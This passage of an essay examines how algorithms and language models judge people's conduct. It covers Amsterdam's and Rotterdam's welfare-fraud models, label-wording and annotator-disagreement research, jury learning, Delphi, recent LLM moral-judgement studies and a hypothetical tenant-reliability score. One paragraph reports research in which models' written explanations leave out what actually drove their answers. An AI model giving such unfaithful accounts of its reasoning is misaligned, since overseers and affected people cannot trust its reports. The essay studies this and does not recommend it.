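De Koning wanted about 12 more months to refine the model. Instead, Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, ended the project in late November 2023. He later said he would have found it very hard to justify so much bias. The city estimated it had spent €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

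Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, found the decision hard to accept because it sent applicants back to caseworkers whom the city knew to be biased. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on AI ethics, asked why people hold an algorithm to a higher standard than an official. This is again the argument for explicit criteria. It is a strong one because the team could at least measure the model's bias and try to correct it, while no one had systematically tried to correct the caseworkers' bias. Van der Vliet agreed that the existing process discriminated, and added that the Council had always said so.

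Still, stopping the pilot was reasonable by the officials' own criteria. They had promised fewer investigations, better selection and less bias, and the pilot delivered none of these. Going back to caseworkers would be easier to defend if the city had then dealt with the caseworkers' bias. The city promised a report on the subject, but by June 2025 had postponed it several times.

### What the cities do now

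Rotterdam stopped using its model after the auditors' criticism. In April 2021 the trade union FNV and the civil rights group Platform Burgerrechten (2021) had urged the city council to suspend the profiling until someone could show it was lawful. Officials removed sex and several language variables that year, but kept age and the number of children.

They then began work on a replacement, which they planned to train only on data about people selected at random, so that old tips and themed checks wouldn't distort it. In January 2023, while that work continued, the city was choosing people to investigate at random. Random selection involves no judgement about how anyone lives, but it calls in more people who have done nothing wrong than an accurate model would.

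The city never introduced the replacement. Algorithm Register's *Re-examining benefit recipients*, last updated in July 2024, explains that officials couldn't rule out that inputs such as language skills were proxies for origin. The same entry states that the old algorithm didn't process age. This conflicts with the city's own list of inputs, on which age ranks first, so a resident who consulted the register would have been misinformed about how the city had judged her.

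Rotterdam has since given its elected politicians a larger role. *Afdoeningsvoorstel toezegging wethouder Struijvenberg over Rapport Rekenkamer Rotterdam kleur bekennen* (Gemeente Rotterdam, 2024), a proposal to the city council, would let councillors decide which values should guide the city's algorithms and which risks are unacceptable. The city revised its rules on AI and algorithms in October 2025, partly in response to the auditors (Gemeente Rotterdam, 2025).

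In Amsterdam, caseworkers again decide which applications look suspicious. Bodaar said in 2025 of using AI to assess welfare applicants, "We're not going to do that anymore." De Zwart would rather the city built an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but haven't applied.

Gemeente Amsterdam (2024) abolished the Participation Council in January 2024, two months after Smart Check ended, because an evaluation had found that the arrangement wasn't working properly. The decision doesn't mention the algorithm. A year later, Gemeente Amsterdam's *Verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet Amsterdam* (2025) set up a successor with six to twelve members, made up of recipients and people from organisations that represent them. It can give unsolicited advice, and the city's executive must explicitly weigh advice that arrives on time but doesn't have to follow it.

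The executive appoints the members. Former members of the old Council can't join because, the city says, it limits how long anyone may serve. Later in 2025 the city also opened membership to people whom the executive judges to have relevant experience, expertise or ties to recipients (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2025).

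## An experiment on how the question put to labellers changes the verdict

In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) kept the items the same and changed the question. People who looked for the features a dress code forbids reported more violations than people who decided whether an outfit broke the dress code. Rotterdam's model learned from cases labelled "fraud" and Amsterdam's from cases labelled "investigation worthy", but comparing the two cities can't show how much the wording mattered, because the cases and the officials differed too.

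### One dress code, two questions

The researchers wrote four fictional rules, based on real ones. Each rule forbade three features, and a photo or comment broke the rule if it had any of them. The researchers collected 2,000 photos or comments for each rule, and 20 people labelled every item under each version of the question.

For the dress code, 439 "feature labellers" judged photos of outfits without seeing the rule. They answered three yes-or-no questions: whether the outfit showed a lot of skin, whether it had text or pictures on it, and whether it included short shorts or a short skirt. The researchers counted a yes to any of these as a violation. Another 601 people, the "rule labellers", read the dress code, said whether each outfit broke it, and then marked which features justified their answer.

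| Rule | Forbidden features | Extra violations from feature labels |
|---|---|---|
| Dress code | A lot of bare skin; text or images; short shorts or a short skirt | Under 8 points |
| Forum comments | Negative remarks about race, religion and the like; threats; obscenity | Under 8 points |
| School meals | High sugar; a significant amount of fried food; less than a full serving of fruit and vegetables | 15 to 20 points |
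| Dogs in an apartment building | Large; not well groomed; looks aggressive | 15 to 20 points |

A gap of 8 points means that if the violation rate were 50% under the feature labels, it would be 42% under the rule labels. These are averages, and on some items the rule labellers were harsher.

Most items were easy to judge. A suit, for example, is clearly fine for the office. The two sets of labels differed significantly on only 3.5% of the comments, but on 37.8% of the meals and 63% of the meals that the feature labellers disagreed about among themselves.

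### Why the answers differ

The researchers also tested whether missing context explained why the feature labellers differed from the rule labellers, since a skirt can seem short in the abstract and still be fine for work. They told another group that the point was to see whether the clothes "could be worn in an office or school setting", then asked about the same three features. This group's answers still differed from the rule labellers'. It made no significant difference whether rule labellers gave their verdict before or after marking the features, or whether the question was about breaking the rule or complying with it.

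Some of the gap may come from arithmetic. If a labeller wrongly says yes to each of three features 5% of the time, and her mistakes are independent, she will report a violation in 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%, of harmless outfits. A rule labeller gives one verdict, so she has only one chance to make a mistake. But this is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because for 11 of the 12 features across the four rules, the rule labellers were also less likely to say that the feature itself was present.

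Balagopalan and colleagues suspect that people give the benefit of the doubt when they know they are passing judgement. Wrongly saying that a woman broke the dress code could get her into trouble, which is more serious than wrongly calling her skirt short. In Zewe's *Study*, an article for MIT News, Balagopalan calls this a hypothesis that the team didn't explicitly test. It fits the results imperfectly, because the gap was larger for meals and dogs than for photos of people, where one might expect labellers to be most careful about accusing somebody.

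People may also consider what a rule is for. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) describes experiments in which they do. One uses a rule against shoes in an apartment, meant to keep the floor clean. Wearing brand-new shoes breaks the rule's wording without dirtying the floor, and walking in with filthy bare feet does the opposite. People's judgements depend on both the wording and the purpose. Similarly, under the dress code, a shirt with a tiny logo has an image on it, so a feature labeller should say yes, but a rule labeller may well think that nobody wrote the code to keep out tiny logos.

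So the wording of a rule doesn't determine when people will think somebody has broken it. On R. M. Hare's view of words like "rude", labellers could give only a description and leave the evaluation to somebody else. The experiment comes close to testing this, and the verdicts changed. That doesn't refute Hare, though, because "not well groomed" was hardly a neutral description.

### What the models learned

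The researchers then trained models on each kind of label. They used ResNet-50, an image-recognition network, for the photos and ALBERT, a small language model, for the comments. They tested both versions on items the models hadn't seen, counting the rule labellers' answers as correct.

For all four rules, the models trained on feature labels were less accurate and more likely to flag an item that the rule labellers had passed. Accuracy fell by about as much as if the researchers had corrupted 20 to 40% of the training labels or thrown away 50 to 95% of the training data. On the comments, switching to rule labels with the small model raised accuracy by 5.5%, while moving to a larger language model with the same feature labels raised it by 2.1%.

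As expected, models trained on rule labels did better on a test that used rule labels as the answers. The test shows how much the choice of question matters, but it can't show that the rule labellers were right. The networks are old, but a newer one that learned the feature labels more accurately would reproduce the same extra violations.

A company might want to enforce this dress code with a camera at the door. It could buy photos in which people have already marked features such as short skirts and bare skin, train a model to find them, and add code that flags a violation if any of the three features is present. Its staff would then face a stricter standard than people would apply after reading the dress code, even though the wording is the same and no manager decided to be stricter. If the company tests the model only against more feature labels, it may never notice.

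Companies have good reasons to do this. Factual labels are cheap, often already exist, and can serve many purposes. Balagopalan and colleagues strongly suspect that the practice is standard, but they could identify only a few examples because developers disclose so little. One system checked what people wore on a construction site, and another enforced the rules of online exams.

### Is the lenient verdict the right one?

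A manager might prefer the machine, because labellers may excuse a short skirt on a slim woman but not on a heavier one. If so, looking only for the skirt would be fairer.

Balagopalan and colleagues answer that prejudice doesn't seem to explain the gap, because it also appeared for meals and dogs, where labellers had little reason to favour one social group over another. That's a fair point about the cause of the gap, but it doesn't show that people are equally lenient about everyone's clothes, or that the factual method is even-handed. In a preliminary check on the forum comments, switching from rule labels to feature labels changed the model's flagging rate by 13.5 percentage points for comments mentioning men and 14.6 for those mentioning women.

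They also point out that using facts can introduce bias, as when COMPAS counts arrests instead of crimes. Marzyeh Ghassemi, the study's senior author, told Zewe that models trained on factual labels are "not even reproducing already-biased human judgments". A company that uses such models may therefore copy some of its labellers' prejudices without their restraint.

If the manager wants a strict dress code, she could tell labellers that every logo counts, however small, or treat an outfit as a violation when only a quarter of them object to it. She would then know that she had made the code stricter and could defend the decision to her staff. She can't easily reproduce the rule labellers' verdicts by adjusting the threshold on feature labels, because the gap between the two is large for some outfits and small or reversed for others.

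Balagopalan and colleagues recommend that anyone worried about biased verdicts collect new ones under conditions that limit the bias. For the dress code, this might mean showing labellers the clothes without the wearer. That would cost more, and somebody would have to decide which conditions are fair. The researchers leave open whether it's better to establish the facts first or to reach a verdict and then justify it. Courts don't always start with the facts, and asking about facts doesn't always make people harsher. In a 1970 study by Simon and Mahan, jurors who first estimated how likely it was that the defendant had committed the crime were less likely to convict.

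Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment directly. It is clearly limited because all the participants were paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, and the researchers chose items in which at least one forbidden feature was arguably present. The gap might be smaller in a real office, where most outfits are unremarkable. Later researchers have mostly studied language models instead. *Beyond Demographic Discrimination* (2026) reports that these models' verdicts also change between factual and normative wording.

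### What a majority vote removes

Having 20 people label every photo is unusual. Many large datasets have only a handful of labels per item, and *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) describes majority voting as still the dominant way to combine them. Suppose five people apply the dress code to five outfits and say whether each one breaks it:

| Outfit | A | B | C | D | E | Majority label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
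| Sleeveless dress | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Vest top | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Sleeveless blouse | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Very short shorts | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Suit | No | Yes | No | No | No | No |

B probably clicked the wrong button on the suit, and the vote corrects the mistake. But D and E didn't make a mistake. They agree that the code forbids very short shorts, and they consistently think bare shoulders are fine. A model trained on the last column will learn that bare shoulders break the code.

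The company could record that 60% of labellers objected to each sleeveless outfit. This would show how many people disagreed, but not whether the same two people dissented each time, so it wouldn't reveal that those two hold a different view of the code.

Measuring agreement can make the problem worse. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a survey of research on labelling, warns that developers who want a high agreement score have to remove the labels or labellers that disagree with the rest. If the company dropped D and E as unreliable, the remaining three would agree on everything except the suit.

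Labellers who share the same values can still disagree. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) separate three causes of disagreement: labellers may misunderstand the task, the policy may be unclear, or people may differ about what is harmful. The researchers fitted a small set of readable rules to each labeller's past answers in a dataset of 350 chatbot conversations. Some labellers turned out to be judging the whole conversation when they should have judged only the chatbot's last reply. Others thought a chatbot that changed the subject after a harmful remark hadn't done enough, and the policy didn't specify whether changing the subject was enough.

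Each cause calls for a different response. If D and E thought the code was for a gym, the company should explain the task again. If the code doesn't mention shoulders, the company should add a rule about them. But if D and E understand everything and think bare shoulders are acceptable at work, clarifying the instructions can only mean telling them to apply a view they don't hold. A majority vote treats all three situations alike. Oesterling and colleagues also found that most of the demographic groups they studied had a recognisable pattern of calling some replies unsafe that the majority had called safe.

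Whether it matters if the company overrules D and E depends on what it hired them for. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes three roles for the people whose ratings shape chatbots: extending the designers' own view to new cases, supplying independent evidence, and having authority to decide. If the company wrote the dress code and only wants labellers to apply it as its managers would, D and E guessed wrong. If it hired them to find out what people consider suitable for work, their answers are evidence that it shouldn't discard. If the staff were promised a say in the code, they have a real grievance when they are outvoted without anyone noticing.

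### Choosing whose judgement to copy

In *Jury Learning* (2022), Gordon, Patel and colleagues proposed a system that predicts how each labeller would judge a new item. The designer must state which labellers count and in what proportions.

They built it to detect toxic comments, using 107,620 social media posts that more than 17,000 people had rated from 0 (not toxic) to 4 (extremely toxic). The labellers had also given their gender, race, politics and other details. Even when the researchers reduced the ratings to toxic or not toxic, labellers disagreed 35.9% of the time.

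Much like a film recommender, the model predicts how a particular labeller would rate a comment, using the comment's text and what it has learned about her and the groups she belongs to. The designer then chooses the make-up of a 12-person jury, for example six women and six men. The program draws 100 juries that fit this description, averages the predicted ratings within each jury, and takes the median of those averages as the verdict. A score of 1 or more counts as toxic.

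For the dress code, the company could seat a jury of seven people who think like A and five who think like D. If each juror has one vote, the jury rules 7 to 5 that a sleeveless dress breaks the code. If the company gives two of A's seats to people like D, the jury allows the dress 7 to 5. The program can also search for the smallest change to a jury that would reverse its verdict, so a woman sent home over her dress could find out how close the decision was and whose views it depended on.

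Predicting each labeller's answer, rather than one answer for everybody, cut the average error on the five-point scale from 0.90 to 0.61. The error fell most for Black labellers, from 1.12 to 0.65, so the standard model had been worst at representing people who are often targets of online abuse.

The researchers also asked 18 moderators of online communities to design juries, and could analyse 16 of them. The original dataset amounted to a jury that was 74% white. The moderators' juries had 2.9 times as many non-white members, and using them reversed an average of 13.6% of the standard model's decisions, mostly on comments that divided labellers more than usual. Those decisions therefore depended on whose judgement the model copied. This doesn't show that the new decisions were better, because to test that, someone would first have to decide whose judgement to treat as correct.

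### Later tests of the idea

In *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives*, Xu, Derricks and colleagues (2025) later rebuilt jury learning with a newer text model and compared it with several other methods on five datasets. It was often among the second-best methods, but it did much worse on the toxicity data that Gordon's team had used. They also divided the data differently, so this isn't an exact replication, but it suggests that the original accuracy depends on details of the set-up.

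A more basic difficulty is that a person's group may reveal little about her judgements. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to predict how 2,614 people had labelled texts for things like politeness and offensiveness. Identifying the individual labeller improved the predictions far more than giving the model her age, gender, race and education. Those four facts hardly helped with people the model hadn't seen before. Gordon's team had found something similar. When their model was given only the labellers' groups, its average error was 0.81, much closer to the standard model's 0.90 than to their full model's 0.61.

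Jury learning handles this better than a system that invents a typical woman or conservative, because it fills each seat with a real labeller. But a company that reserves four seats for women over 60 in the hope of including a particular view of skirts may not get that view.

The people a jury is meant to protect from the majority may also be the hardest to predict. In *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026) tested 15 algorithms on 46 datasets and found larger errors for labellers who disagreed more with everyone else. Predictions for a person didn't improve significantly when that person had labelled more items. The 15 algorithms didn't include jury learning, but its designers warned that software which groups similar people together can erase unusual views. If that happened with the dress code, D would have a seat on the jury, but the program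 would sometimes cast her vote the wrong way.

One alternative is to ignore demographics and group labellers by how they answer. *Beyond Majority Voting* did this and got better results than either a majority vote or a separate model of each labeller. In the invented table, this method would group D and E together because of their views on shoulders, whatever their age or gender.

### Who picks the jury?

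Gordon and colleagues describe an imaginary founder of a news-sharing site who tries out several juries and agrees with members of her community on which to use. They decide to add women to the jury for articles about women's issues. This would be a good way to choose, but the software doesn't require it. A manager could just as easily try juries until one banned the clothes he dislikes. The researchers themselves say that if a designer seats racist jurors, the model will be racist.

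They also warn that a platform could use a jury to avoid blame for its decisions. A company might tell the woman in the sleeveless dress that 12 of her peers had ruled against her. But the company chose the jury's composition, and the jurors never saw her dress or discussed it with each other. A program predicted their votes from answers they had given about other clothes, possibly years earlier.

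To limit such abuses, Gordon and colleagues want organisations to publish the make-up of their juries and let the people affected dispute it, much as lawyers in American courts can object when the other side removes jurors for improper reasons. Publication would improve on a majority vote, because people can dispute 12 listed seats much more easily than thousands of labels. But the woman also needs someone who can change the seats to listen to her objection.

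Even a fairly chosen jury can become outdated as people's views on clothes change. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) proposes regularly recruiting new labellers and retiring those who have served longest, so that the jury keeps up with the population it represents. For the dress code, somebody would still have to decide whether that population is the staff, the customers or the managers.

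## Language models as judges of people's conduct

The labellers in the 2023 dress-code experiment applied one rule at a time. Two years earlier, the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle had released Delphi, a system meant to judge almost anything. Visitors to its website typed in an act and got back a verdict such as "it's rude". Delphi was a language model, a program that learns patterns from large amounts of text and produces text in reply. Newer models overtook it long ago, but its makers published their training data, so readers can trace its verdicts to the people who supplied them.

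### Where Delphi's verdicts came from

*Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) shows how a few extra words could change Delphi's answer. Delphi rated killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save a child as okay, and killing a bear to please a child as wrong. It rated ignoring a friend's phone call as rude, but not during working hours. Each answer classed the act as good, bad or discretionary, meaning up to the individual.

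Delphi learned from 1.7 million judgements, about 1.5 million of which came from an earlier dataset, *Social Chemistry 101* (Forbes, Hwang and colleagues, 2020). That dataset was built from 104,000 one-line situations. About 62,000 were titles of posts from two Reddit forums, where people confess things or ask whether they have behaved badly. The rest were sentences from short stories and headlines from the advice column Dear Abby. Paid workers wrote rules of thumb inspired by each situation, as if for a five-year-old, such as "It is rude to run a blender at 5am". They also graded the act in each rule from very bad to very good.

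People who post about their quarrels online had a large influence on which acts Delphi learned about. The researchers used the titles of Reddit posts but left out the votes in which users had ruled on each case. The verdicts came instead from 137 workers, of whom 89% were white, at least 80% had been to college, and 94% had spent ten years or more in the United States.

Forbes and colleagues knew that people disagree, so they had workers record the judgement each rule expressed, even if they disagreed with it, and separately estimate how many people would agree. The instructions gave "It's okay to have an abortion" as a rule that about half of people would accept. But the Delphi team's later list of what they took from the dataset for training doesn't include these estimates, so Delphi apparently learned a verdict for each act without learning which verdicts were controversial.

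### Whose morality it was

An early version of Delphi responded to "Aborting a baby" with "It's murder", and a later version responded with "It's acceptable". Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkır (2022) describe this change in *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* and say the second answer may be closer to the average American view. But in a 2021 poll, 59% of Americans wanted abortion to be legal in all or most cases and 39% wanted it to be illegal, so no single verdict could represent both groups.

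Researchers gave Delphi questionnaires that psychologists use to study moral views. They put many of the statements to it in ten wordings and counted how often it agreed. Delphi ranked personal autonomy above religion and community, and care and fairness above loyalty, authority and purity. It always agreed that everyone's welfare matters equally, but never that one may harm some people for the greater good. Surveys find roughly these views among young, liberal, highly educated Westerners, who probably supplied most of the labels Delphi was trained on.

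Delphi's judgements matched its labellers' likely politics imperfectly. It approved of pulling a switch that would kill one worker to save five. It also condemned 11 of 16 harmless breaches of custom that people in an earlier study had found odd but not wrong, including putting ketchup on a chicken Caesar salad. Fraser and colleagues had to infer the labellers' politics from general studies of such workers, so the match is only suggestive.

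According to Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*, Delphi rated spending $15 on one's children's Christmas presents as reasonable, $15,000 or $15 million as okay, and only $15 billion as wasteful. Some visitors to Delphi's website got racist and sexist verdicts, and the site had a disclaimer within days.

Delphi's makers called it a model of descriptive ethics, meaning that it predicted what people think is right or wrong, whether or not they are correct. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), a critique of the project, calls it "an inconsistent model of normative ethics." The critics have a point, because Delphi's answers are worded as verdicts. Someone who types in what she did last night reads "it's wrong" rather than "most of our American labellers would call this wrong."

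The team's earlier paper on Delphi says that it predicted "the correct judgment" 92.8% of the time. *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) instead says that Delphi's answers matched crowdworkers' labels 92.8% of the time, and describes those workers as mostly educated, white and American. The later paper also reports failures, such as Delphi calling it normal to eat with the left hand in India, where many people find this offensive.

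The researchers also tested Delphi on 8,094 statements that a given group has a given human right. Delphi disagreed with 1.3% of them, most often when they concerned poor or homeless people. When the researchers changed "have the right" to "should have the right", the figure fell to 0.2%. Some of Delphi's apparent bias against poor people may therefore have been a fairly accurate description of how society treats them.

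Jiang and colleagues defend learning from examples partly because it leaves less room for researchers' own moral views. It does to some extent, since the researchers didn't have to judge each situation themselves, but they still chose the datasets and the form of the answers. They made further choices to reduce Delphi's biases, training an improved version on 78,131 questions from the public, mostly about race, gender and other identities, and experimenting with adding ten moral rules from the philosopher Bernard Gert.

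### Calling an act wrong and wanting something done about it

Rai, Kuang and colleagues (2026) reused 450 of the everyday situations from *Social Chemistry 101* in their study *Beyond Right and Wrong*, choosing acts that the original workers had judged badly. They asked 871 Americans how onlookers would feel, what they would do and what they should do. The answers depended heavily on how well the onlooker knew the offender:

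| Onlooker | Does nothing | Confronts the offender |
|---|---|---|
| Family or close friend | 22% | 35% |
| Colleague or acquaintance | 38% | 12.5% |
| Stranger | 60% | 8% |

The researchers put the same questions to GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude 4.5 Opus, GPT-OSS-20B, Llama 4 Scout and Gemma 3 12B. The models predicted gossip and verbal confrontation too often. The last three, whose weights are openly available, overestimated gossip among acquaintances by up to 66%. When the models were asked what onlookers should do, their answers shifted from gossip to confrontation, while people still preferred restraint.

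The models weren't harsh about everything. For strangers, four of the six shifted towards doing nothing. GPT-5.2 and Gemini rated the acts about as wrong as people did, and Claude rated them as less wrong. So a model can roughly agree with people about what counts as bad behaviour and still call for more of a response to it. This matters for scoring because a score attaches consequences to conduct, whereas a colleague who thinks Ana was rude to cancel dinner will usually do nothing about it.

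Models with similar overall accuracy also made different mistakes. Claude missed 27% of the reactions that people expected from strangers, and 20% of the reactions it predicted were false alarms. Llama missed only 4%, but 31% of its predicted reactions were false alarms. Amsterdam's officials faced a similar choice between missing cases and bothering innocent people, and a business that buys a model may make that choice without noticing.

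Rai and colleagues suggest that the models' training data may contain too much outrage and too little everyday tolerance, that later training may reward decisive answers, and that safety policies may encourage the models to condemn things openly. They did not test any of these explanations. They also note that people tend to overestimate how much others punish, in which case the models are exaggerating estimates that are already too high.

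### Who is likely to get the job, and who should

Delphi's answers changed when "have" became "should have". *Beyond Demographic Discrimination* tests newer models on the same distinction, using 697 invented scenarios from hiring, housing, education, criminal justice, customer service and content moderation. Each scenario has two people with identical qualifications, one from a group that usually does well, such as white men, and one from a group with a documented history of worse treatment. The researchers asked each model who was likely to get the better outcome, and then who should get it.

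One study measured how often a model treated two people equally when asked what should happen, and subtracted how often it did so when asked what was likely. Claude Sonnet 4.6 treated them equally in 79% of cases on the first question and about 24% on the second, so it scored +0.55. Claude Opus 4.6 scored +0.52. Both models often predicted discrimination without recommending it. GPT-5.5 scored −0.14 because it treated the two people equally more often when predicting than when deciding. Results for Mistral Large 3, GPT-OSS 120B and Qwen3-32B varied by subject. Of the 15 possible pairs of models, 13 differed by more than chance would easily explain.

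The researchers acknowledge that counting equal treatment as the right answer is a value judgement. Someone who supports affirmative action might think the disadvantaged candidate should win a tie.

The scores depended strongly on the wording of the prompt. In hiring and housing, the question about what should happen ended with an instruction to select one candidate, and GPT-5.5's score rose to +0.02 without it. In a simplified version of the prompt, removing single words such as "should" or "likely" changed a model's score by up to 0.46 and altered the models' order.

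All six models also favoured whoever came first when they had to choose between identical candidates. The researchers had always listed the privileged candidate first, so Sonnet 4.6 looked biased in favour of privileged people until they swapped the order and found that it mostly favoured the first name. An employer who pastes in applications alphabetically could end up preferring Abbott to Young, though nobody involved believes that an early surname is a merit. Part of a model's standard may therefore not reflect anyone's view.

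Real applicants are rarely identical, so these results don't show how the models would rank an actual shortlist. But close calls are common in hiring, and position could decide them.

### Criteria from philosophers and from models

Zhu and Lazar (2026) are more optimistic about models in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* They re-examined MoReBench, a set of moral dilemmas for which philosophers had written criteria that a good analysis should meet. Models' essays on the dilemmas had met only about 60 to 75% of the criteria. Zhu and Lazar asked models to write the criteria instead. Claude Opus 4.6's lists covered 89% of the philosophers' criteria, GPT-5.4's covered 88%, Gemini 2.5 Pro's covered 84%, and even the small Llama 3.2 3B's covered 81%.

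They then looked for what each side had missed, using 11 models and 100 dilemmas:

| Kind of point | Only in the philosophers' lists | Only in the models' lists |
|---|---|---|
| Consequences, harm or benefit | 917 | 878 |
| Practical wisdom or framing | 542 | 2,559 |
| Limits of what one knows | 285 | 829 |
| Duties, rights or autonomy | 237 | 397 |

Most of the extra considerations the models raised are about how to think through a problem, such as separating facts from assumptions or connecting the reasoning to the conclusion. Zhu and Lazar accept that some philosophers wouldn't call these moral considerations. The philosophers mentioned effects on careers and institutions more often than the models did, and deception and dignity less often.

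Zhu and Lazar also argue that many of the philosophers' criteria were too specific by MoReBench's own standards. They had GPT-5.4 rewrite those criteria and Gemini 3.1 Pro check the results. This changed 44% of the criteria and raised the average score of the same model-written essays from 70.9 to 89.3.

This is a fair criticism of the benchmark if the original criteria did break its rules. But one model chose which criteria to rewrite, another approved the new wording, and a third marked the essays. If models help to write the standard they must meet, it may drift towards what they already tend to produce. Scores will go up whether the rewriting corrects the criteria or causes this drift.

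Listing Ana's volunteering and her late bills is also easier than weighing them. Zhu and Lazar say that their method can't fully test whether a recommendation follows from the considerations, and that a model may do well on tidy dilemmas but fail when it has to work out for itself what matters. They cite a finding that irrelevant emotional details can shift models' moral judgements by more than 30%, and a folder of someone's messages contains many such details.

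### How a standard gets into a general model

A company that builds a chatbot doesn't need to decide how many points to deduct for paying a bill late, but the chatbot will still make judgments about late payment.

A language model gets some of its standards for judging conduct from the text it is first trained on. In learning to predict the next word, it picks up what people tend to call reliable or rude. Even small models could list most of the philosophers' points, so much of this moral vocabulary probably comes from the first stage of training. Later training affects which considerations a model brings up and how firmly it concludes.

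In that later stage, developers commonly pay people to compare pairs of replies. InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, learned from about 40 contractors, who agreed with one another roughly 73% of the time, as Ouyang and colleagues reported in "Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback" (2022). A second model learns to give each reply a score, *r*, so that the chance of a rater preferring reply A to reply B is

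P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Suppose that 70% of raters prefer a reply calling Ana unreliable to one giving her the benefit of the doubt. The harsh reply then scores higher by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. Training makes high-scoring replies more likely, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. If these are the only two possible replies and the model was equally likely to write either before training, the odds in favour of the harsh one become e^(0.85/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. When β is 1, the model writes the harsh reply 70% of the time, which matches the share of raters who preferred it. When β is 0.25, it does so 97% of the time. An engineer who set β to 0.25 for unrelated reasons would therefore make the model give the majority's view of Ana almost every time.

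Developers also write principles down. In 2022, Anthropic introduced constitutional AI, a method in which a model compares replies against written principles, replacing some of the comparisons made by people. The principles Anthropic published in 2023 drew on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service. OpenAI's Model Spec, first published in 2024, ranks instructions by source. OpenAI's own rules override those of a business that deploys the model, and the business's instructions override the user's.

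Anyone can read and criticise these documents, but a general principle about fairness doesn't specify how many late replies make someone unreliable, so the model's answer has to come from the rest of its training. The company also decides when to change the principles. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, had about 1,000 Americans draft an alternative set, and roughly half of its ideas overlapped with the company's. The public could evidently write such principles, though Anthropic still chose whether to use them.

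The last source is the business that deploys the model and writes its prompt, the instructions that come with each request. A few words in the prompt can affect the model's judgments as much as months of training.

### A reliability score from Ana's messages

Suppose a letting agency gives a general-purpose language model everything an applicant has written to the agency and asks it to rate the applicant's reliability from 1 to 10. The agency won't show a flat to anyone rated below 6.

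The model returns a score of 5 for Ana, who has sent the agency three messages. She took two days to answer its first email and explained that she had been working nights. She asked to move a viewing by an hour, and whether the rent could be due on the 6th because her employer pays her on the 5th.

| Judgement | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| Applicants should get a score, and those below 6 should not see a flat | The agency |
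| The quality that matters is "reliability" | The agency |
| Messages can stand in for it, without any record of rent payments | The agency |
| A two-day delay is a bad sign | The model |
| Working nights doesn't excuse the delay | The model |
| The question about rent suggests money trouble and not careful planning | The model |
| All this adds up to a 5 and not a 6 | The model |

The agency picked the threshold without knowing what sort of person the model would rate as a 6. If the agency switches to another model, or the developer updates the current one, the same threshold may exclude different people. The manager can truthfully say he never decided to penalise night workers, and the developer has never heard of Ana.

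The agency could test this by changing her first reply to the same day and leaving everything else alone. If the model then gives her a 7, the delay had lowered her score by two points. This is the kind of check that Kleinberg and colleagues had in mind, but the agency would have to repeat it several times, since the same model can give different answers to the same request.

Asking the model for its reasons is less dependable. In "Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think" (2023), Turpin and colleagues gave models worked examples in which the right answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, but their written explanations almost never mentioned the pattern. An explanation of Ana's 5 might likewise cite her late reply and leave out what actually lowered the score.

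Developers can also restrict such uses. Anthropic's 2024 usage policy barred customers from scoring people's trustworthiness or social behaviour without notifying them or getting their consent. The letting agency would break that rule if it kept its ratings secret, but Anthropic could enforce the rule only if someone noticed the breach.

### The same judge in many places

If one landlord distrusts people who work nights, Ana can try another. Suppose ten agencies each wrongly turn away 20% of good applicants. If their mistakes are unrelated, the chance that all ten turn her away is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. If they all use the same model with the same prompt, and it gives each of them the same answer, the chance is one in five, even though each agency is as accurate as before.

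In "The Algorithmic Leviathan" (2022), Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman argue that a single firm's arbitrary decision needn't wrong anyone, but that the same arbitrary rule applied across a whole sector can shut people out of opportunities altogether. Similarly, Hayek was willing to let employers judge merit only because there were many of them with different ideas about it.

Using several models would help less than one might hope. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg, Peng and Garg compared more than 350 models on two public leaderboards and a CV-screening task. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when different companies had built them. In the tests of moral judgement, the models differed widely in how they separated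 predictions from recommendations, but all six favoured the first candidate on the page. In Rai and colleagues' study, the models' ratings of how strongly people would feel also bunched together where people's own ratings were spread out.

One reply is that businesses can tell a model to apply whatever standard they like. Delphi applied one moral standard to everybody, but a general model can follow one set of instructions for a monastery and another for a nightclub. A letting agency could tell it to ignore how quickly people write back, to count missed appointments, and never to hold a question about money against anyone. Human landlords' standards aren't very diverse either, and many landlords share the same prejudices.

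I find this reply convincing about what models can do, but less convincing about how busy people will use them. An agency that asks only for "reliability" gets the model's default standard, as does every other agency that writes the same short prompt. Instructions also work best against problems somebody has thought of, and few managers would think to worry about the order in which they paste in the applications. To get a standard of its own, the agency has to decide what counts, what doesn't and what excuses a lapse, which is much of the work it bought the model to avoid. By then it has written a list of criteria that it could show to Ana.

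## The European Union's ban on social scoring

If Ana's letting agency operates in the European Union, it may have to justify its criteria to a regulator as well as to her. Article 5(1)(c) of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, prohibits some social scoring, but most scores remain legal. Whether a score is banned depends mainly on where an organisation uses it and how harshly it treats people who score badly. The designers still largely decide what counts as good conduct.

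### What the article prohibits

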